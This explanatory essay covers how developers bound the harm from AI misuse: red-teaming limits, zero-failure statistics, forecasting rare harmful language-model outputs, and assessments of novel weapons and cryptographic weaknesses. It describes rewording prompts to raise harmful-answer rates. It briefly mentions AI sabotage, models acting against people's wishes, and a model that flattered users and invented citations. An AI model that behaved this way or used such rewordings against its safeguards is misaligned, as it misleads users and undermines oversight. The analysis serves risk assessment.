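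Once a team has found a route, experts can judge how severe the harm would be. They have something definite to examine, unlike experts who have to estimate "all other causes". Their judgements can still change with the procedure. RAND's scores, for example, dropped after discussion.

A red team's success rate measures how often its attempts work, not how likely an attack is. Red-teamers try because someone has asked them to, and real attackers differ from them in number, motive and skill. If 20% of a team's attempts work, we still don't know how many people would make such an attempt. The rate can also change when the organisers rewrite the instructions.

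Red-teaming also cannot establish an upper bound on harm. A team that finds nothing worse than the listed scenarios may have searched in the wrong places or stopped too early. Statisticians can sometimes calculate a bound from an unsuccessful search, but it applies only to the kinds of attempt that the search sampled.

### Findings that stay secret

The more serious a finding, the stronger the reason not to publish it. Mouton and colleagues left out details that could help an attacker and called the two models only A and B. Outsiders can therefore check their arithmetic but cannot repeat the exercise with the same models. Some of SIGMA's clients were intelligence agencies that Andrews was not allowed to name. Feffer and colleagues do not publish the harmful responses they collected, but offer them to researchers and affected developers on request.

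Red-teaming results are easier to publish openly when the harm is less severe. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, a report on an exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, includes verbatim examples of participants' prompts and the model's answers. Readers can judge whether those answers were harmful.

This difference probably distorts the public record. If organisers publish mild findings and withhold severe ones, worst-case estimates based on published exercises will tend to be too low. Secrecy can also hide weak work, because outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly a company searched when it says it found nothing serious.

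Outside researchers cannot always run their own checks. One of the practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access to its models after the team's red-teaming, which required generating harmful content, broke the terms of use.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers who cannot publish their instructions should at least report details such as how specific the instructions were, who took part and how long the exercise lasted. Outsiders could then see how wide the search had been, though they would still have to trust the organisers about what it found.

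## What can be inferred when testing finds little or nothing

When a test finds nothing harmful, the model may still do harmful things too rarely for the test to catch them. If the trials are a random sample of the ways people will use the model, statisticians can calculate how common failures could still be. They can also estimate how much of that use would be unlike anything in the test, and extrapolate from a small test to millions of uses. These methods work much less well when some users are trying to cause harm.

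### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails at a rate p and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

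| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read a journal report of an operation with no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves.

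The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire when analysts use them in further calculations, and recommends starting from what is already known about the likely rate. This is good advice for a familiar operation, but assessors of a new capability may know very little about it.

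Combining several limits also exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose testers run 100 clean trials on each of ten equally common types of request. The limit for each type is 3%, and so is the average of the ten limits. But pooling all 1,000 clean trials gives a limit of 0.3% on the overall failure rate.

### Estimating what has not been seen

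The rule of three treats every trial as either a failure or a success. Testers can often learn more by sorting what they see into kinds and counting how often each appears. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Take a kind that has probability p on each observation. The chance that it is absent from the first n observations and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n observations is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing this by n gives almost the same expression. Adding up over all kinds gives the Good–Turing estimate:

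chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, works through an example based on the three-letter sequences in German naval keys. It simulates 2,000 messages, in which 1,009 different sequences appear, 802 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next message uses a new sequence is therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of a further 1,000 simulated messages, 41.2% used a sequence that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

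*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that, when observations are independent, the estimate's bias shrinks in inverse proportion to their number. The paper's worst-case figure implies a typical error of at most about 1.8 percentage points for 2,000 observations.

But the estimate gives only the total probability of everything unseen. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most work on the problem estimates only this total. In the textbook example, the 40% is the combined probability of 16,567 possible sequences, and the calculation doesn't show which is most likely.

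Ecologists use a related formula to estimate how many kinds exist in total:

total kinds ≈ kinds seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In another example from the textbook, a program had behaved in 61 distinct ways after 200,000 inputs, and the formula predicted a total of 65.5. After 400,000 inputs the count had already reached 67. Statisticians generally treat the result as a lower limit.

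All these figures depend on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate how much of a machine-learning system's use falls in situations with too little data, and it has to define those situations first. Suppose a red team reports 200 harmful uses of 40 kinds, 20 of which appear once. The estimated chance that the next finding is of a new kind is 20/200, or 10%. If the organisers merge the 40 kinds into ten broad categories that each appear several times, f₁ and the estimate both fall to zero, although the findings are the same.

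### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have tried these estimates on a problem much like the search for uncatalogued routes. A fuzzer looks for flaws in a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and it may run for a week without finding any. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed using methods from ecology to estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals a flaw when none has appeared so far.

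With no flaws to count, testers count the different ways the program behaves. The argument treats inputs that reveal a flaw as kinds of their own. If testing has found no flaw, all of those kinds are still unseen, so:

chance of revealing a flaw ≤ chance of seeing a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

For example, if 100,000 inputs produce 50 behaviours that appear only once, the next input has at most about a 0.05% chance of revealing a flaw. Böhme checked the estimates by fuzzing six widely used programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

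*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets such a figure, for security, as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed. This holds only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a tool that is no more efficient.

Many fuzzers also learn from their results. They keep inputs that reached a new part of the program and make small changes to them, so the chance of finding a particular flaw rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates of the remaining risk are then systematically and substantially too low. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may have needed to search orders of magnitude longer.

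Good–Turing estimates can also be too high. Testers often count each section of code as a separate kind, and a single input can reach hundreds of new sections. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input raises the number of sections seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one section no other input reached. There are three of these, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the standard method's.

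Corrections for searches that learn are less settled. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, divide a search into short stretches during which the probabilities change little, and extrapolate from them. For four of five programs, this made the error in predicting how fast a search would reach new code at least ten times smaller. Other researchers have suggested that the bias becomes negligible late in a search, once f₁ has fallen to equal f₂. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test that claim, partly with artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

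Human red-teamers also learn during a search. Someone who finds a harmful use will try variations on it, so a kind of misuse that had appeared once soon appears five times. That lowers f₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, and makes the search look more complete, although nobody has explored anything new.

### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. A test that records one answer per request will usually miss this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each request's probability of producing the harmful answer. It then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

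They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the highest scores, theory suggests an approximately straight line:

ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst request then shrinks by about the same factor, which is 1.5 in this invented example.

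| Number of requests | −ln p | Chance that the worst request produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Testers who recorded only one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful.

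To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Four Claude models answered the requests. In most tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick but misses other answers with the same content.

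The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, making the model look safer than it was. For a worst-case estimate, this is still a clear improvement over a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, which gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

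In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance that at least one request gets a harmful answer, which can be high even if the chance for each request is low.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for sets of requests up to a thousand times larger than the one in the original test. Popular models receive billions of requests a day, so a developer would have to extend the forecast line much further. As with the power laws fitted to past attacks, the developer cannot tell from the data whether the line stays straight that far out.

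### Newer methods

These forecasts need the probability of a harmful answer to each request, which takes many sampled answers to measure when harmful ones are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They collect answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the copy. For example, if 20% of the copy's answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate for the original is 0.02%. Their method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

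Their results also show that a single answer to each request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Ordinary rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the worst of 25 rewordings raised it from about one in a million to 19%.

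Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst results among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the 70% were new wordings of requests already in the 30%. Predicting the results for a new kind of request would be harder.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) covers even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in very small models. Some methods found no examples and estimated the probability as zero, while others gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu argue that the best choice of method depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A method that tends to overestimate may suit an assessor who is worried about a catastrophe, even if another method is more accurate on average.

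### Attackers do not sample at random

All these methods assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.01% of use, and a model responds harmfully to it half the time. A random sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the test will probably find no failures and the testers will report an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit is correct for now, because the true failure rate is 0.005%. But if people learn that these requests work and start making them more often, until they are 2% of use, the failure rate rises to 1%, more than three times the limit, though the model hasn't changed.

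Developers can reduce this problem for ordinary users by sampling from real conversations and repeating the calculation as use changes. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts this way to monitor a model after release. Sampling works less well against a determined adversary, who has no reason to behave like an average user and may be looking for the requests that a random sample leaves out.

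An adversary can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then repeat whatever worked or tell other people about it. The average success rate across all users may still be far below 0.3%, but it no longer reflects what this person can do. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may.

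Testers can instead search deliberately for failures, as an attacker would. This is often better preparation for an attack, but the rule of three doesn't apply because the trials are neither random nor independent. Jones and colleagues add that testers who search deliberately can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

The methods also assume that the judge, whether a person or a program, recognises a harmful result. If the judge notices only a share s of harmful results, the rule of three becomes:

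upper limit ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If s, the chance of detecting a harmful result, is 20%, then 1,000 apparently clean trials give a limit of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and acknowledge that they make mistakes. Uncatalogued routes pose a more serious problem, because a judge checks for harms that someone has already described. If a new kind of misuse combines several answers that each look innocent, s may be zero, in which case no number of clean trials gives a limit.

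### How often is not how bad

Even when all the assumptions hold, these methods only put an upper bound on how often failures happen, not on how much damage they do. A bound of 3,000 failures in a million uses might mean up to 3,000 rude messages or up to 3,000 chances for someone to start a disaster. Good–Turing likewise estimates the chance that the next finding will be new, but not whether it will be worse than the others.

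Extreme-value methods can extrapolate size as well as frequency if testers measure the size of each result. For tests that compare a program's behaviour on similar inputs, *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates how likely a longer search is to find a larger difference than any so far. A misuse test has no equivalent measurement, because it produces only an answer, and the damage depends on who reads it, what they do next and who tries to stop them.

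## How developers assess weapons and weaknesses nobody has catalogued

Developers have to assess some harms that no test measures and no list contains. Two cases from 2026 are public. In February, Anthropic assessed whether its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons of a kind that has never existed. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, but did not say which cryptography. Nobody knows how someone could cause harm with the new kinds of weapons, but a few people know at least part of how someone could do so with the cryptographic weaknesses. Everyone else has to judge the danger of those weaknesses from what these people choose to disclose.

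### COVID-19 as a yardstick

Anthropic assessed novel weapons separately from known ones because the damage could be greater and the people making them would probably be more sophisticated. It was also, by definition, less certain about everything involving novel weapons. It focused mainly on moderately well-resourced programmes, including teams with expert support. It planned to consider individuals and small groups if AI became capable enough to make a threat from them plausible.

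Anthropic had no particular weapon to examine, so it could not calculate the damage. Instead, it used COVID-19 as a benchmark and considered weapons that might do damage "far beyond" it. It reasoned that known weapons could already do enormous harm, and that a deliberately engineered new one might be worse than anything on record, including natural pandemics.

Like Woo's downward counterfactuals, this approach has no rule for where to stop. Ten times the damage of COVID-19 and a hundred times the damage would both be far beyond it. Comparing harm with COVID-19 gives a rough lower end of the range, but a worst-case estimate needs the upper end.

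It may be enough for setting priorities, which was Anthropic's immediate purpose. The company wanted to know whether the threat belonged among the few it studies most closely, and concluded that the threat could cause more damage than any it had left out of the report. It also thought that defences against such weapons would be hard to build, and that rare catastrophes give developers little warning and few chances to learn from mistakes.

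### A chain of unlikely steps

Anthropic's argument about likelihood has three steps. A well-resourced group would have to try to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, in breach of international agreements. It would have to succeed. Someone would then have to release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". In symbols, the argument is:

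P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(release | success)

Anthropic put no numbers in the chain, so the ones here are invented. If the chance of an attempt in a given year is 10%, the chance of success is 10% and the chance of release is 20%, the combined chance is 0.2% a year, or about once in 500 years. A model that doubles the chance of success doubles the combined chance. If attempts also become twice as likely because the project looks more feasible, the combined chance is four times as high as it was originally.

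If all three figures are too low by a factor of three, the total is too low by a factor of 27. Parnell and colleagues had criticised the bioterrorism assessment for relying on this kind of multiplication.

The first step may also be more likely than the argument suggests. Anthropic itself cited a US State Department report as credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist despite the international ban. Such a programme may not be trying to make something unprecedented, but it already has people, money and a willingness to break the rules.

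Some later evidence of attempts by users comes from Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026), which includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the broadcaster WDBO, unnamed users had tried to get help with research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic selected notable cases from the activity it detected, so they don't show how common such attempts are.

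### What the tests could show

Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the kinds of AI help most likely to matter in developing a novel weapon, so its tests could give only a general indication of risk. Without knowing where a weapons programme would get stuck, nobody can say which abilities to test or what score would be dangerous.

The company based its judgement on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The evidence included automated tests, trials with experts and red-teaming.

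| Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated test of creative work on harmless problems | Model scored 0.603, people with PhDs 0.14 |
| Six short computational tasks | Model passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper one on three |
| Difficult analytical problems | Model scored 0.615, people 0.573 |
| Trial in which experts wrote a detailed plan | 5.6 critical failures on average |
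| Trial in which experts wrote reports on new ideas | Some reports worried some assessors, but none worried all of them |
| Two days of expert red-teaming | Model was useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently original |

The model outscored people on both automated tests in the table that have a human score. Anthropic called the first of these a weak signal because it was unclear what score would indicate danger. The case for low risk therefore depended mostly on the trials and red-teaming, which required experts' judgement.

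The plan-writing trial gave the clearest result. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures would rule out the level of ability it was worried about, and the plans averaged three times that many. In the planning trial for known weapons, by contrast, the result was close to the threshold.

The red-teamers found that the model was overconfident, agreed with people too readily, invented citations and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. These faults hinder original research, but developers are trying to fix them in every new model.

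The trial of new ideas is harder to interpret. No report worried all the experts, which could give Anthropic some reassurance. But the experts who were worried may have been right, as in the earlier example about averages.

The scores may also have understated what a determined attacker could get from the model. Anthropic had removed some of the training data to reduce dangerous abilities, and accepted that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the model might be able to undo this.

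### What "low" means

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It rated the other three categories lower, with known chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI models both "very low but not negligible" and automated research "very low". Giving the least certain category the highest rating is a sensible way to treat uncertainty.

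None of these ratings corresponds to a number. One reader might take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred each year, and another one in a million. If the harm were a million units, the expected harm would be 10,000 units a year on the first reading and 1 unit a year on the second.

The low-risk rating also relied solely on an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to pose a serious risk. Anthropic designed its strongest filters to block help with known weapons and had not extended them to everything that might contribute to a new one. It worried that wider filters would obstruct beneficial research, and it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. If the model turned out to be more capable than the tests suggested, the filters would not necessarily stop it from helping someone develop a new weapon.

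### A narrower threshold

Anthropic (2026) revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, several times between the February and August reports. The Next Web reports that one revision changed the threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

In August, Anthropic said that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, the same finding might have meant that the models had crossed the threshold. Webull, a trading platform that publishes company news, reports that Anthropic still rated the risk as low and still emphasised the uncertainty. By then, the models were more capable and the test for crossing the threshold had changed.

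The new wording is defensible. The old threshold was vague, because almost any good reference work helps a researcher significantly. Assessors can compare a model with human experts more easily than they can decide how much help is significant. If a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to making these weapons, the new threshold also focuses on that obstacle.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts substitution as the main scenario but worries about looking only at it. A model could, for example, help a team that already has its experts work much faster without replacing any of them. The February red-teamers had similarly called Claude Opus 4.6 a "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it considered whether the model could meaningfully speed up expert researchers, so its practice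 seems broader than the wording of its threshold.

Mowshowitz also argues that a threshold does little good if a company changes it when a model is about to cross it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to do it, especially when a decision is pending. He expects Anthropic and its competitors to treat an obviously dangerous model as dangerous regardless of the threshold, and to find a way around the threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. If he is right, these decisions depend more on the company's judgement at the time than on the written rule.

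Mowshowitz's most general objection is to a different part of the August report, where Anthropic explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient for the risk of AI models acting against people's wishes. The report considers eight specific pathways to that harm. Mowshowitz replies that handling these eight is good evidence about unknown pathways only if the company had not prepared for those eight in particular. He compares this to testing a model on questions it has not already seen. The same reasoning applies to misuse, because defences designed around a list of attacks will do well against those attacks whether or not they would stop others.

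### The review of Mythos 5.1

Outside reviewers examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 was below the new threshold. They agreed that the model probably had not crossed it, but thought the evidence depended too heavily on a few people. Some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons.

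Such a small group can establish little, as the method behind the rule of three shows. If three randomly chosen experts examine a model and none is alarmed, the 95% upper limit on the share of all such experts who would have been alarmed is 63%, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. With ten experts, the limit would be 26%. This is only a rough guide, because experts on a panel are not a random sample and they discuss their reasons as well as vote. But a panel of three could easily miss a concern that half of the field would share.

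The reviewers also suspected that one automated test failed to draw out the model's full ability. Human participants had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which would have cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They wanted Anthropic to raise the model's allowance, or at least show how the score changed as the allowance grew. They added that Anthropic appeared to have introduced no new automated tests for this threshold since May.

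The reviewers' strongest criticism was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, although it had given outside organisations a nearly finished version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some other risks. The reviewers had only the published evidence, so they could agree that Anthropic's conclusion followed from it but couldn't check whether the unpublished results also supported that conclusion. As a model for future checks, they pointed to a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's risk reports. SecureBio describes an assessor who can see all the private evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

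Private access made a difference to the review of another part of the August report. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside assessor with similar access might also accept the overall verdict on novel weapons but disagree about how close the models are to the limit.

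### Weaknesses that stayed secret

The cryptography case began with a discovery instead of a hypothetical weapon. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in recent months. The flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers.

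The companies had told the US government about their findings, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries broke them completely or only weakened some of the assumptions behind them. That difference largely determines the worst case. Without this information, people online made increasingly alarming guesses.

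Secrecy also prevents outsiders from estimating how many weaknesses remain. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said how many weaknesses each found or whether any were the same. With those numbers, outsiders could try the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, which is to mark the fish in one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. For example, if two teams searched independently and each found ten weaknesses, five of them the same, then each team found about half of the total. The total would be about 20, and about five would remain unfound. Similar AI models may tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which would make this estimate too low.

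Withholding such details is reasonable because anyone who learned exactly where a weakness was could start working on an attack, while replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that stopping the research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. But outsiders cannot check the conclusions, just as they cannot check secret red-teaming results.

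### How officials described the danger

Governments had spoken first. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued a reassuring joint statement. The NSA also published a more urgent notice of its own, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), answered journalists' questions, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

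| Speaker | Description of the danger | Timetable for new cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies together | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade quickly |
| NSA alone | "A significant threat", when combined with quantum computing | The most sensitive US networks should speed up at once |
| NCSC | "No immediate threat" | Unchanged, with the highest-priority systems due by the end of 2030 |
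| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Their own systems by the first half of 2027 |

These descriptions are compatible but leave a lot open. A threat that isn't both immediate and widespread could still be immediate for a few targets, or widespread in a few years. One that isn't immediate for the public could be more urgent for governments. Whitehouse came closest to saying who was at risk. He thought the discovery would remain a matter of national security, did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said that people generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts.

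All four descriptions are mainly about timing, and none gives the size of the possible damage. The NSA's phrase "significant threat" covers both the new discoveries and the older concern about quantum computers, so readers can't tell how much the discoveries add to the threat.

Information sent today may be at risk even without an immediate threat. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. If they succeed, moving to new cryptography in 2027 won't protect a message they copied in 2026. The worst case therefore depends partly on how much sensitive information adversaries already have and how long it needs to stay secret.

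Independent experts could add little. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports them saying there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This usefully corrected the rumours, but it was weak reassurance while the people with the evidence were keeping it secret. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, said he was fairly surprised by the NSA's warning and called it quite rare. Whitehouse's confirmation that the discovery was "new" and "valid" was better evidence than either comment, although he had learned of it through classified channels and left questions about its origin to the NSA.

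### Whether anyone had anticipated it

The four categories of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's February report did not include cyberattacks or cryptography. Mowshowitz found it odd that the August report still left cyber risks out of its main threat models. He understood the argument that a cyberattack might not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thought the company had to deal with cyber risks in practice. Anthropic had suggested another reason in February, when it said that AI-assisted defences outweighing AI-assisted attacks was easier to imagine for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

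According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. A category as broad as cybersecurity can cover a cryptographic discovery even if nobody predicted it.

Both companies were also looking for such weaknesses, whatever their frameworks covered, and said that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, had already described two improved attacks found with an earlier model. Neither affected systems in use, but after that a discovery that did was foreseeable, although nobody could have said which system it would affect.

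Governments had been preparing for years for today's cryptography to be broken, but they expected quantum computers to break it. A US executive order in June had directed agencies to speed up the move to new standards. Those standards rely on different mathematics, so they also protect against the weaknesses that the AI companies found, which hardly anyone had expected. This is the best argument for planning around consequences as well as attack routes.

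### A bound, an estimate or a judgement

Neither case produced a numerical estimate of harm. GovAI's bioterrorism study had produced one by specifying the attackers, the ability they gained and how much more common that ability became. Anthropic would have had to guess nearly every figure to do the same for a weapon nobody has described, and a precise total would have seemed more reliable than it was. But a rough range would have shown how much its experts disagreed. It is hard to say what evidence would contradict a rating of "low, with substantial uncertainty".

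| | Novel weapons | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Possibly far beyond COVID-19, with no upper limit | Not published |
| Likelihood | Low, based on a chain of steps without numbers | No immediate threat, and no published probability |
| Evidence available to outsiders | Summaries of tests and expert trials | Official statements |
| Closest thing to a bound | None | The new standards are unaffected |

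Anthropic's assessment of novel weapons is a reasoned judgement whose steps outsiders can follow and dispute, as the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 did. Outsiders can dispute much less in the cryptography announcements, although British officials confirmed that the discovery was real.

The companies' claim that the weaknesses don't affect the new standards is the closest thing to a bound on harm in either case, but it limits only which systems are exposed, not how much damage an attack on them could do. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, but the other 30% could include some of the most valuable targets, and the figure doesn't cover messages that adversaries copied earlier. The limit also holds only while the new standards remain secure. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published separate research on theoretical weaknesses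 in two of the new algorithms, though CyberScoop reports that these weaknesses were not serious enough to stop anyone using the algorithms.

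## Release decisions and legal rules when no firm bound exists

A company with a finished model has to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold it, even if nobody can set an upper bound on the harm from misuse. Lawmakers have a similar problem when they write rules for models that don't exist yet. Both need a way to make decisions when the worst case is uncertain.

### Four decision rules

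In this invented example, a developer worries that its model may open a serious attack route that nobody has listed. The figures show net harm, which is the harm from misuse minus the harm prevented by the model's protective uses, so a negative figure is good. The last column assumes a 4% chance that the route exists.

| Choice | No unlisted route | Unlisted route exists | Expected net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
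| Release to everyone | −30 | 1,000 | 11.2 |
| Release to vetted users | −10 | 100 | −5.6 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who wants to minimise expected harm will release the model to vetted users only, but that choice depends on the 4%. If the chance were below about 2%, it would be best to release the model to everyone, and if it were above about 9%, to withhold it. The main objection to this rule is that it needs a probability for something nobody has identified. In the fault-tree experiments, people set the equivalent figure for "all other problems" much too low.

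Guarding against the worst case requires no probability. The developer compares the largest figure in each row (1,000, 100 and 0) and chooses the smallest, which means withholding the model. The developer would do the same if the chance of the route were one in a billion, or if releasing a model with no such route prevented 900 units of harm instead of 30. Applied strictly, the rule can forbid almost any useful technology, because someone can always imagine it contributing to a disaster. It can even forbid withholding the model, if someone imagines an epidemic costing 5,000 units that the model would have helped to stop. The rule is easier to defend when the damage would be irreversible, the probability really is unknown and people can get most of the benefits another way.

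A developer can also set a limit and require the estimated harm to stay well below it. Suppose the limit is an expected net harm of 20 units and the safety margin is 15, so the estimate has to be 5 or less. Release to vetted users meets this requirement, but release to everyone, at 11.2 units, does not. The margin is hard to choose. A margin of 15 units allows for the chance of an unlisted route being about 1.5 percentage points higher than estimated. If the developer estimated that chance at 3% and it was actually 10%, release to everyone would meet the requirement, although its expected net harm would be 73 units. Developers can learn from experience how much test scores tend to rise with better tools, but they have no such record for routes nobody has found.

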